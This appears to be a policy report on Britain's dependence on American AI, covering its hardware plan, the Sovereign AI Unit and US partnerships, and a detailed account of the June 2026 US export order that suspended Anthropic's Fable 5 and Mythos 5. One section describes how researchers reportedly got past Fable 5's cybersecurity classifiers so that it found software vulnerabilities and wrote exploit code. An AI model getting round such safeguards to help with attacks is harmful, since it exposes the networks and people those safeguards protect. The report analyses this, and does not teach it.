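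On 8 June 2026, four days before the American order to Anthropic, ministers announced a plan to reduce Britain's dependence on foreign chips. The AI Hardware Plan, in the UK Government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, was worth £1.1 billion and included the £750 million machine due in 2030. The government set aside £400 million of that for next-generation chips. It offered £150 million of the chip money as an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets an agreed specification. The commitment covers chips that run AI models after training, some of which British start-ups such as Fractile and Olix are designing. If they succeed, part of the chip design will be British, but factories abroad will still have to make the most advanced chips.

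The Edinburgh supercomputer shows how slowly public computing projects can move. Sunak's government promised money for an exascale machine in 2023, but in January 2025 Clifford was still urging ministers to decide on it. Ministers had not opened the tender for Edinburgh when they published the Hardware Plan in June 2026.

### The Sovereign AI Unit and its £500 million

The government set up the unit that Clifford had recommended, with up to £500 million in funding. The unit's early work was modest and would not have helped a hospital whose AI supplier had cut off its service. It put £8 million into OpenBind, a consortium that produces data for drug discovery, expanded a fellowship scheme, and gave computer time to researchers, including a Cambridge team whose model helps to discover new materials.

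On 16 April 2026 ministers relaunched the unit as a kind of venture capital fund, with the investor James Wise as chair. The UK Government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* says one aim is to reduce reliance on "a small number of foreign tech giants" for critical AI. The fund's first investment was in Callosum, whose software lets chips from different makers work together, which could make it easier to switch away from Nvidia's chips.

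Six more start-ups received time on the public supercomputers, up to a million chip-hours each, which is equivalent to using all of Isambard-AI for about a week. Two of the six are directly relevant to the danger of a switch-off. Doubleword helps organisations run and audit models on their own systems, and Cosine makes coding models that can run entirely on a customer's own computers. The other four work on brain disease, biological manufacturing, simulated worlds and AI agents that learn from use, which are only distantly linked to resilience.

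The fund's second investment, later in April, was in Ineffable Intelligence, the company of the former DeepMind scientist David Silver. Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, also announced five agreements that give the fund first refusal when a company next raises money. A first round of grants for datasets and automated laboratories, worth between $1.3 million and $12 million each, was open until 5 June, according to the US International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026). By the time of the shutdown, the fund had made a few early investments and handed out computer time, but it was too soon for either to have reduced anyone's dependence.

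First refusal lets the government invest but not stop a sale, so it does not resolve the question Girolami and Wooldridge asked about foreign takeovers. Ministers can block a takeover or attach conditions under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but it is unclear whether they would do so against an American buyer during a trade negotiation.

### The agreements with American companies

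Private companies promised far more than the state did. During 2025 the government signed memoranda of understanding with Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere. The memoranda covered the use of AI in public services, skills, research on AI security and the companies' own expansion in Britain. In September Britain and the United States agreed a Technology Prosperity Deal, which provides for joint research, shared computing and cooperation on regulation.

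Alongside the deal, Microsoft pledged £22 billion for infrastructure, eleven times what the government had committed to public compute, and Google pledged £5 billion for research and infrastructure. Nvidia also promised £2 billion for British start-ups and backed a plan for new data centres. Ministers said companies had pledged a total of £68 billion in investment since January 2025.

Hazell, who works at the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, wrote in June 2026 that Nvidia's pledged money was reaching start-ups in London, Oxford, Cambridge and Manchester. OpenAI, by contrast, had paused Stargate UK, its British data centre project. European Business Magazine's *The UK Just Launched a £500m AI Fund* cites a Bloomberg report of 9 April that attributed the pause to energy costs and uncertainty about regulation. The government's memoranda with companies are not binding, so it can enforce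 little if a company changes its mind. Anthropic's two best models became unavailable to British users in June despite the company's memorandum with the government.

In these projects Britain supplies the land, the electricity and many of the customers, while the American companies keep control of the chips, the cloud service and usually the model. In October 2025 OpenAI offered to store British customers' data in Britain, but where the data is stored does not affect whether the company can withdraw a model.

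### The government's case for partnership

Kendall (2026) gave the fullest defence of this approach in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at the defence think tank RUSI on 28 April. She said that Britain would keep using the best technology and welcoming foreign investment "because that is what our public services and economy demand". She defined sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience" in areas of national strategic importance, which is much closer to Williamson's concern than the mostly industrial definition she had given MPs in 2025. But she did not name which services had to keep running if a supplier was lost, and she remained committed to the American deal.

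She also argued that other countries would have a reason not to cut Britain off if it made something the rest of the world needed, such as chip designs or expert testing of AI models. She proposed building up such strengths with allies including Canada, Japan, Germany and France.

In January she had said that Britain "shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on data centres, as The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* reported. Oliver Ilott, a senior official in her department, went further in June, saying he wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models.

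The evidence supports the government's argument about speed. Girolami and Wooldridge thought a British model would take at least 18 months and probably much longer, and the big machine that might use British chips will not arrive until 2030. The one quick success, the tenfold rise in public compute, came from buying American hardware. A hospital that wanted an AI tool in 2025 could not wait for a British supply chain, and waiting would have done little for its patients. But ministers treated speed as a reason to sign access agreements without asking what would happen if access ended. They could have had the American tools and paid for a fallback as well.

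### "Managed dependence"

The most detailed criticism of the policy came in November 2025 in *Navigating AI Sovereignty*, a brief that ai@cam produced with two other Cambridge institutions, the Bennett School of Public Policy and the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy. It draws on a July 2025 workshop where people from universities, civil society, industry and policy discussed how much each part of the AI industry matters for sovereignty and how strong Britain is in it. The brief also reviews policy in the EU, the United States and Singapore, and five earlier British programmes, including the introduction of 5G.

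The workshop collected informed opinion but did not measure dependence, and the brief does not count public contracts or the systems that would fail. The workshop also took place before the Technology Prosperity Deal and nine months before the relaunch of the Sovereign AI fund, so part of the criticism addresses a policy that has since changed.

The participants rated Britain strong in research, talent, regulation and chip design. They rated it weak in several areas that they thought critical: compute, foundation models, chip manufacturing, energy, finance for growing companies, and the ability of public institutions to adopt British products. The brief focuses on the last of these. The government pays for the supply of AI through research grants, supercomputers and investment in start-ups, but public bodies then buy AI from established foreign companies because that is easier for each of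 them. British start-ups lack a large first customer, known as an anchor customer, so they struggle to earn revenue and to prove that their products work. Some sell themselves to foreign owners or move abroad. Public money therefore pays for research that Britain then loses, and for continued dependence on foreign suppliers.

The brief gives the example of Tract, an AI company that closed after two years. Its founders called the British market "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change", but founders of failed companies have a reason to blame the market, and one closure is weak evidence. A stronger argument is that a country cannot store AI capability for later, because models go out of date and engineers learn what works by seeing people use their systems. If hospitals did not use a British fallback in normal times, it would probably be poor when they needed it.

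ai@cam answered "not yet" when asked whether the policy could let Britain influence the AI it relies on. Its summary of the findings presented the risk that the investment strategy could lead to "managed dependence". The evidence isn't strong enough to treat that phrase as a verdict, as some people have. The warning was still sound, because American companies were at the centre of the policy and the agreements gave Britain access to their models without obliging them to pass on the skills to build or run similar ones.

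The brief recommends that public buyers, starting with the NHS and government digital services, consider whether each AI purchase builds British capability or deepens dependence. It also recommends rewriting the partnerships to require knowledge transfer, using competition law against lock-in, and connecting open-source models with public computers and public customers. A month earlier, in the Bennett School article *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, Turobov (2025) called for a law reserving a growing share of non-defence AI contracts for British-owned firms.

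A quota would create demand quickly, but it could leave a hospital with a worse tool at a higher price. It might also break trade rules, since Britain and the United States both belong to a World Trade Organization agreement that opens many larger public contracts to each other's companies. The assessment that ai@cam proposes is less restrictive and easier to defend, though a busy buyer could treat it as a formality.

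Procurement had featured in the 2023 taskforce announcement, and Clifford made it a large part of the Action Plan, where he called the state the AI industry's biggest customer. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published his advice to buy from innovative suppliers "from the UK and around the world", and made no particular provision for a foreign supplier being cut off. By spring 2026 ministers had begun to do more for British sellers. The Ministry of Defence had ring-fenced £400 million for British innovation, including AI, and companies in the Sovereign AI fund were to get early chances to sell to government. The £150 million chip commitment followed in June, and another 2026 scheme, the UK Government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, applied the same approach to everyday services.

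### How much the public sector depends on American suppliers

AI now assists with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, and 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities have used a government-built tool that writes up their meetings. The department gave these figures in a progress report but did not say how many of the scans would stop if an American company withdrew its cloud service or model.

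The best-known figures do not separate out what British public bodies, such as councils and hospitals, have bought. Computer Weekly's figure of almost 80% for Microsoft and AWS covers private companies as well as public bodies. Kendall told her RUSI audience that five companies control 70% of the world's AI compute, up from about 60% a year before, but that figure measures concentration in the industry worldwide.

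If public bodies buy cloud services roughly as everyone else does, most of their cloud spending goes to American firms. Hazell reports that speakers at London Tech Week in June 2026 acknowledged the public sector "still leans heavily on US-owned tech stacks", and PoliticsHome has called the likely results of losing American cloud and AI services "catastrophic". Neither gives a percentage, and even a reliable figure for spending would be a poor guide to the danger, because a cheap tool in an emergency department can matter more than an expensive one in a back office. It would also miss British products that run on American models, like the hospital's summary tool.

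The figure was missing partly because nobody had the job of producing it. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models, the Sovereign AI Unit invests in companies, and each department buys its own software. As ai@cam pointed out, there was no clear process for finding out which systems already in use were vulnerable because of foreign control. In June 2026, a minister who wanted to pay for fallbacks would first have had to ask hospitals, councils and departments which systems they were running.

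## The US order that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, the day after British ministers announced their AI Hardware Plan. The two share an underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had safeguards against helping with certain dangerous tasks. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. The payments company Stripe had tried it on a 50-million-line program and reported that in a day it made a change throughout the code that would have taken a team working by hand more than two months.

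### The safeguards and the reported way past them

Models of this class are good at finding vulnerabilities, the mistakes in software that let intruders in. This helps defenders repair the mistakes, but it also helps attackers exploit them. Anthropic had therefore limited an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). They received it through Project Glasswing, a programme that began in April.

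Anthropic added classifiers for Fable 5, which are smaller AI systems that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously, so they also flagged harmless requests, but they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

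Getting past safeguards like these is called jailbreaking. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class. Anthropic warned at the launch that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. Outsiders who were offered rewards for finding one had found none in more than 1,000 hours, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Only the safeguards separated the public product from the restricted one, so a universal jailbreak of the cybersecurity classifiers would have given anyone with an account much of what Mythos 5 could do.

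Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report within three days of the launch.

### Friday 12 June

Officials spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told the news site Axios. But according to a source at Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not describe.

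Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time (10:21 p.m. in Britain). It obeyed in less than five hours, and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Eastern (3 a.m. on Saturday in Britain). Most of its British customers would have found out when they woke up.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, described an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes a slightly different order from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in which Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Under those terms, Anthropic could still serve a British hospital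 if it obtained permission. But it had no licence on the Friday night, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for serving foreigners without one.

### Which power Lutnick used

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licences for civilian exports. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules.

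A new export control normally begins with a public rule, often with a comment period. BIS can skip these steps by privately sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular export. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, calls the Anthropic order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

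The letter to Anthropic cited two provisions. One lets BIS demand a licence when there is a risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will use the product. The other concerns temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never used the second provision before, according to an expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

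The first provision fits the letter badly because it deals with spies in a short list of countries, while Lutnick applied the licence requirement to everyone who was not American, including citizens of close allies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd and adds that he did not explain which military uses the models made possible. He may have reasoned that a Chinese agent could sign up from London as easily as from Beijing.

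### How serving someone in California can be an export

US export law covers knowledge as well as equipment. If an American company shows the secret design of a controlled product to a British engineer working for it in California on a temporary visa, the law treats the company as having exported the design to Britain, even though neither she nor the design has left California. This is called a deemed export, and the law treats it this way because she could take what she has learned back to Britain. The rule does not apply to American citizens or to foreigners with permanent residence.

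A deemed export takes place only if the employer "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. Giving an Anthropic researcher from Manchester a copy of the model's weights would probably count. Letting the researcher ask a hosted model questions is much less clearly a release, because users only send and receive text and never see the weights or the code.

*Harvard Law Review* calls treating this exchange as a release "a considerable stretch". In 2016 BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that having only potential access to technology is not one. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that users can extract more from an AI model than from ordinary software, because a rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies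 of doing this. But a skilled engineer can also reconstruct something like the source code of a finished program, and the deemed export rules expressly exclude finished programs.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more willing to give the government the benefit of the doubt. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework plausible and separated three things that Commerce might have been controlling:

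| What the control covers | Whom it would affect | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff at Anthropic, since the weights never leave its servers | Well |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyber attack | Foreign users who could obtain such answers | Arguably, if an answer is information needed to build a controlled product |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Doubtfully, because export rules have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

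Lutnick chose the broadest version. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already did so. The Biden administration had also written a rule that put some model weights on the control list, but Trump's officials rescinded it in May 2025.

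On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for his legal and factual grounds for the order. Their twelve questions included whether Commerce had carried out the consultation that the 2018 Act requires before it controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech had sued the government on 23 June, arguing in part that using a model is not an export.

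The legal objections look strong to me as far as remote use is concerned, but they would have done little for a British customer.

 Anthropic disagreed with the order and still obeyed it the same evening, and nobody sued for another eleven days.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order left American citizens free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them. A company that sells AI online may know a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these reveals nationality. A customer in Texas may be French, and a British citizen in New York may be exempt as a permanent resident.

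Business customers are even harder to sort. An American bank may have one account shared by thousands of employees of many nationalities. Its software may also send requests automatically on behalf of someone Anthropic cannot identify. Greenberg Traurig warned that a foreign employee who used Fable 5 indirectly, through a sales or coding tool, might also count as receiving an export. Since the order took effect immediately, the only sure way to comply was to turn both models off for everyone.

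The order also stopped any foreign researchers at Anthropic who worked on the safeguards from using the model whose safeguards the government wanted improved.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew all this and used a rule about foreigners to take the model away from Americans as well. The same officials had spent the day asking Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether, which gives that view some support. Export law gave them no obvious way to stop an American company from selling to Americans within the United States.

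Britain may have benefited because the order also deprived American companies of a product they were paying for. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking for the models to be restored. Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to consider checking the nationality of people who use their AI tools. If suppliers adopt such checks, they could obey a future order by cutting off only foreigners, and fewer Americans would have a reason to complain.

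### The dispute over the danger

Trump's adviser David Sacks gave the fullest public version of the government's case on X the next day. He said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. According to Sacks, the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks described the result as "operability of a cyber weapon" and said officials had imposed the control reluctantly. Tom's Hardware reported that he also said it was up to Anthropic to act next.

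Unnamed sources gave other reasons. One told the news site Semafor that officials also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Better classifiers on Fable 5 would address Sacks's complaint, but they would not keep an intruder out of Mythos or strengthen the government's security.

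Anthropic replied on the evening of the order that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It doubted that anyone could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaking. It argued that if one narrow flaw was enough to recall a product, no frontier developer could release anything.

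By the end of the month, Anthropic had also reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models, could write the one piece of code that demonstrated an attack. If so, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did not keep this ability from China, which already had it in Kimi K2.7.

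Anthropic ran these tests on its own product while preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong interest in the result. Its first statement also did not mention the code demonstrating an attack. But it named the models it had tested, and Amazon and the government both had the original report and could have contradicted it. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published a technical assessment. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", but he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

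On the published evidence, the flaw was narrow, but the government could still reasonably have feared the next one. Someone had found a gap within three days, and the British testers had made progress towards a much larger one. If officials had waited for proof of a universal jailbreak, a criminal might have found one first. Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to stop an unsafe release, but it argued that they should do so through a process set out in law, with clear standards and technical facts.

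Anthropic's relations with the administration make the government's motive harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk". The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the June order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, which counts against the idea that the order was motivated by a grudge. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If so, the company and its customers could rely on that approval for only three days.

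### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and lifted the licence requirement for some users of Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the change covered organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American companies and public bodies, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

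He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help to develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic published a longer set of commitments the same day:

- It will give the US government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and lend staff to help with the testing.
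- It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on attackers before it publishes them.
- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and give the government computing power for testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Some of these commitments were not new, since Anthropic had been working with American officials on testing for nearly two years. Anthropic also did not promise to ask permission before each release. But the commitments show what the US government could obtain by turning off a product for less than three weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares and also had to worry that the government might switch its models off again.

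Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so customers who returned to Fable 5 in July got a slightly more restrictive product than before.

### How long the interruption lasted, and for whom

News reports vary on how long the interruption lasted, from two weeks to three. The licence requirement lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) also gives 18 days. Users lost Fable 5 late on 12 June, Eastern time, and Anthropic had restored it by midday on 1 July, so the outage lasted between 18 and 19 days, about six times as long as the model had been on sale beforehand. Customers who reached Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud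 may have waited longer, because on 30 June Anthropic promised them only to restore access as quickly as possible.

The table shows what customers could use at each stage.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 and older public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June to the evening of 12 June | Everyone | Glasswing partners | Everyone |
| Evening of 12 June to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Everyone |
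| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Organisations on Lutnick's list, as Anthropic reconnected them | Everyone |
| From 1 July | Everyone | A set of American organisations, with wider access still under discussion | Everyone |

Most users lost little, because they could go back to Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best generally available model until the previous Tuesday. A hospital that tests a new model before letting it summarise patients' records is unlikely to have moved to Fable 5 within three days. The companies most likely to notice were software firms that had switched immediately or whose tools automatically select the newest model.

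The episode is therefore poor evidence of how much damage a long switch-off would do, but much better evidence of how quickly one can happen and how much warning customers get. If the order had covered Opus 4.8, on which customers had built products for longer, the hospital's summaries would have stopped that night too.

Organisations that defend computer networks had more to lose, because they wanted these models for abilities that Opus 4.8 could not match. Some kept an older version, Mythos Preview, including two American companies that confirmed they could still use it: Dragos, which protects industrial systems, and the network equipment maker Cisco. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Constantin concludes that who kept the model depended on the export rule rather than merit. Axios described weakened cyber capabilities among allies around the world, and Washington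 turned down Britain's request for an exemption.

Access also returned unevenly. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were all American, and when Lutnick lifted the last formal controls, Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about access for other partners in the US and abroad.

 A foreign agency could therefore have no legal barrier in its way and still be waiting for Washington to agree.

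### American control over new models since June

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI, on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. It provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can show the government a new frontier model up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers would choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the president could not have created a licensing system by executive order without a law authorising it, and that the courts would soon have stopped him.

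Commerce's use of export controls changed what "voluntary" meant in practice. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, instead of to everyone as it had planned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. The company did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). The administration approved a general release on 8 July.

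OpenAI's customers faced less disruption than Anthropic's, because nobody can build a product on a model that has not been released. Checking models before release can avoid sudden withdrawals, so British users have reason to prefer it. But they would still receive each new model only once American officials were satisfied, and after the American organisations those officials had chosen as partners.

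When Kessler appeared before Congress in July, a member asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. He answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework but did not publish it. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the steps since April together amount to a licensing system, although no single step would. Officials set the standards, decide who receives a model early and influence when the public can have it. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. He objects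 that a president can now do this in secret, without a law from Congress or a clear route to a court, and could use the power to favour friends or punish critics.

Developers can still legally release a model without a licence, but Kessler's answer makes "de facto licensing" a fair description for the largest American companies, which have seen what happened to Anthropic. The voluntary framework offers them a way to avoid the same treatment, but it is no guarantee if Fable 5 did pass a government test before its launch.

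In October the framework's text was still secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it. Tech Policy Press had also asked in August which models were covered. It suggested that officials could publish a simple threshold while keeping their hacking tests classified, so that developers would at least know when a review applied to them.

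Conner's other question, the one that matters most to Britain, is whether the framework prevents American companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. The AI Security Institute was able to help test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch because Anthropic gave it access. If the framework forbids such early access, Britain could lose its chance to inspect models before their release, even if Washington never orders another shutdown.

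## How Britain responded, June to September 2026

Downing Street officials spent the weekend after the order trying to regain access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They telephoned people across the US administration to ask for a British exemption from the export control, according to Ingham (2026) in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*. By Monday they had made little progress. A person with knowledge of the talks said there were "security issues to consider".

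The reported answer came within a day. Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, relayed a Telegraph story in which a source said Britain had "zero chance" of special treatment. Koopman described the source only as familiar with the matter, while Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, referred to someone close to Trump. Administration officials also indicated that if they relaxed the controls, they would probably do so for every country at once.

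The prime minister, Keir Starmer, took the request to that week's G7 summit at Evian-les-Bains in France, seeking access for British citizens and companies. An American official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", because the controls were meant to protect American technology. *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), an article on the conservative American site Human Events, repeats the Post's account but includes no reply from Trump.

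Everyone quoted about the exemption, in London and Washington, was anonymous. One of them forecast "zero chance", which Stan's headline misrepresents as a rejection by Trump. Britain never got an exemption of its own, as that person had forecast.

The official's reasoning is less convincing, because Lutnick had imposed a licence requirement, which allows for exceptions. Under his list of 26 June, a British engineer at an approved American company could regain access to Mythos 5 while British companies were still waiting.

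An exemption might also have helped Britain less than Downing Street hoped. Anthropic could not have identified British users of Fable 5 any more easily than American ones. Restoring access to Mythos 5 would have been simpler, because Anthropic knew the few organisations that used it and could have reconnected the British ones. A request to exempt only a few security bodies would probably have been easier to grant and more useful, but none of these reports mentions one.

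Britain also had no part in the main negotiation. Anthropic's executives met Commerce Department officials in Washington on 15 June. Lutnick reportedly joined remotely for part of the meeting, which ended with the controls still in place. A senior White House official told the New York Post that it was "all about working things through with Dario", meaning Anthropic's chief executive. British users got Fable 5 back once the company and the US government had settled their dispute, and there is no sign that Starmer's request sped this up.

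### Narayan's argument and the evidence of losses

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said under his own name that "a decision taken in another country" had left the world's most advanced AI "cut off for everyone in Britain". He complained that Britain treated every other threat to its sovereignty "with deadly seriousness" but had not learnt to do the same with this one. He argued that the ban underlined the importance of building "sovereign AI capability" at home.

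He was right about who had decided, since British ministers had no say in the order. But he did not mention that Americans had lost the same models at the same time, or that older models still worked. The episode also counts against his earlier definition of sovereignty as having enough "strategic leverage" to ensure continued access. In June Britain had a memorandum with Anthropic, a technology deal with Washington and an institute that had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, but its ministers still failed to get an exemption.

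Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what Britain lost, whether in money, working hours or delayed treatment. Anthropic could probably supply the best figure, because it can see how many British accounts used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June and what they did afterwards. Without that figure, the only evidence is journalists' assertions and inferences from the dates.

Ingham writes that thousands of small and medium-sized British companies have built customer-service tools and software around frontier AI. That may well be true, but they must have built nearly all of it before Fable 5 existed, on models the order didn't affect. A firm that had already switched to Fable 5 might have spent a day or two restoring settings and repeating tests, but it did not fall behind American competitors, because they had lost Fable 5 too.

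In the New Statesman article *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) makes the more careful claim that British companies building on American models would be working a step behind if such blocks became frequent. The June order did not have this effect, but an order that left American users connected would. For example, if a developer released a new model every three months and British firms received each one a month late, they would spend a third of their time selling products built on an older model than their rivals had.

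There is no reported loss for hospitals, as one would expect when a model has been on sale for three days.

Security teams are the most likely to have lost something. An earlier Mythos model was so good at finding vulnerabilities in widely used software that finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about it. A British bank that wanted to find the vulnerabilities in its own systems before criminals did could not get the same help from Opus 4.8 as from Mythos 5. But few organisations had Mythos 5, and it is unclear how many of them were British. Anthropic was still negotiating over its international partners on 30 June, so the loss probably affected a handful of British organisations and lasted longer than the 18 days of formal controls.

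If the American officials were right about the danger, Britain also benefited, because criminals who might have used Fable 5 to attack British networks lost access to it too. Anthropic's tests suggest that this benefit was small.

Narayan's statement is more convincing as a warning about the next order than as an account of damage in June. His proposed remedy would not have helped much that month, because no British model could match Fable 5.

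### Research money, a British stack and a new prime minister

On 23 June, eleven days after the order, Britain announced a £60 million research initiative. It came so soon that it was probably already in preparation. The sum is about an eighth of the Sovereign AI Unit's budget. Girolami and Wooldridge estimated in 2023 that even £100 million would not be enough to build a British equivalent of ChatGPT. The research may train people who could later build or run a fallback, but it could not keep a service running if another order came that summer.

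Parts of the technology industry wanted something much larger. *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026), published in Computer Weekly in July, presented the case that Britain cannot rely on its allies, so the government must fix funding for start-ups and do more to build a full technology stack. That stack would include every layer of an AI service, from the chips up to the application. Private investors were already moving in this direction, and Ingham mentions a £1 billion plan for a "fully sovereign" network of AI infrastructure in Britain. Companies that sell such infrastructure gain from public alarm about foreign suppliers, but the alarm may still be justified.

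The June order is weak evidence that Britain needs a full stack, because only the model layer failed. The American chips in British data centres kept working, and the American clouds went on serving other models. The cheapest way for Britain to protect itself against a repeat is to have a second source for models. A complete stack would also protect it against a ban on chip sales or the loss of a cloud provider, but it would need chip factories that Britain does not have and that no amount of start-up funding would produce within a few years.

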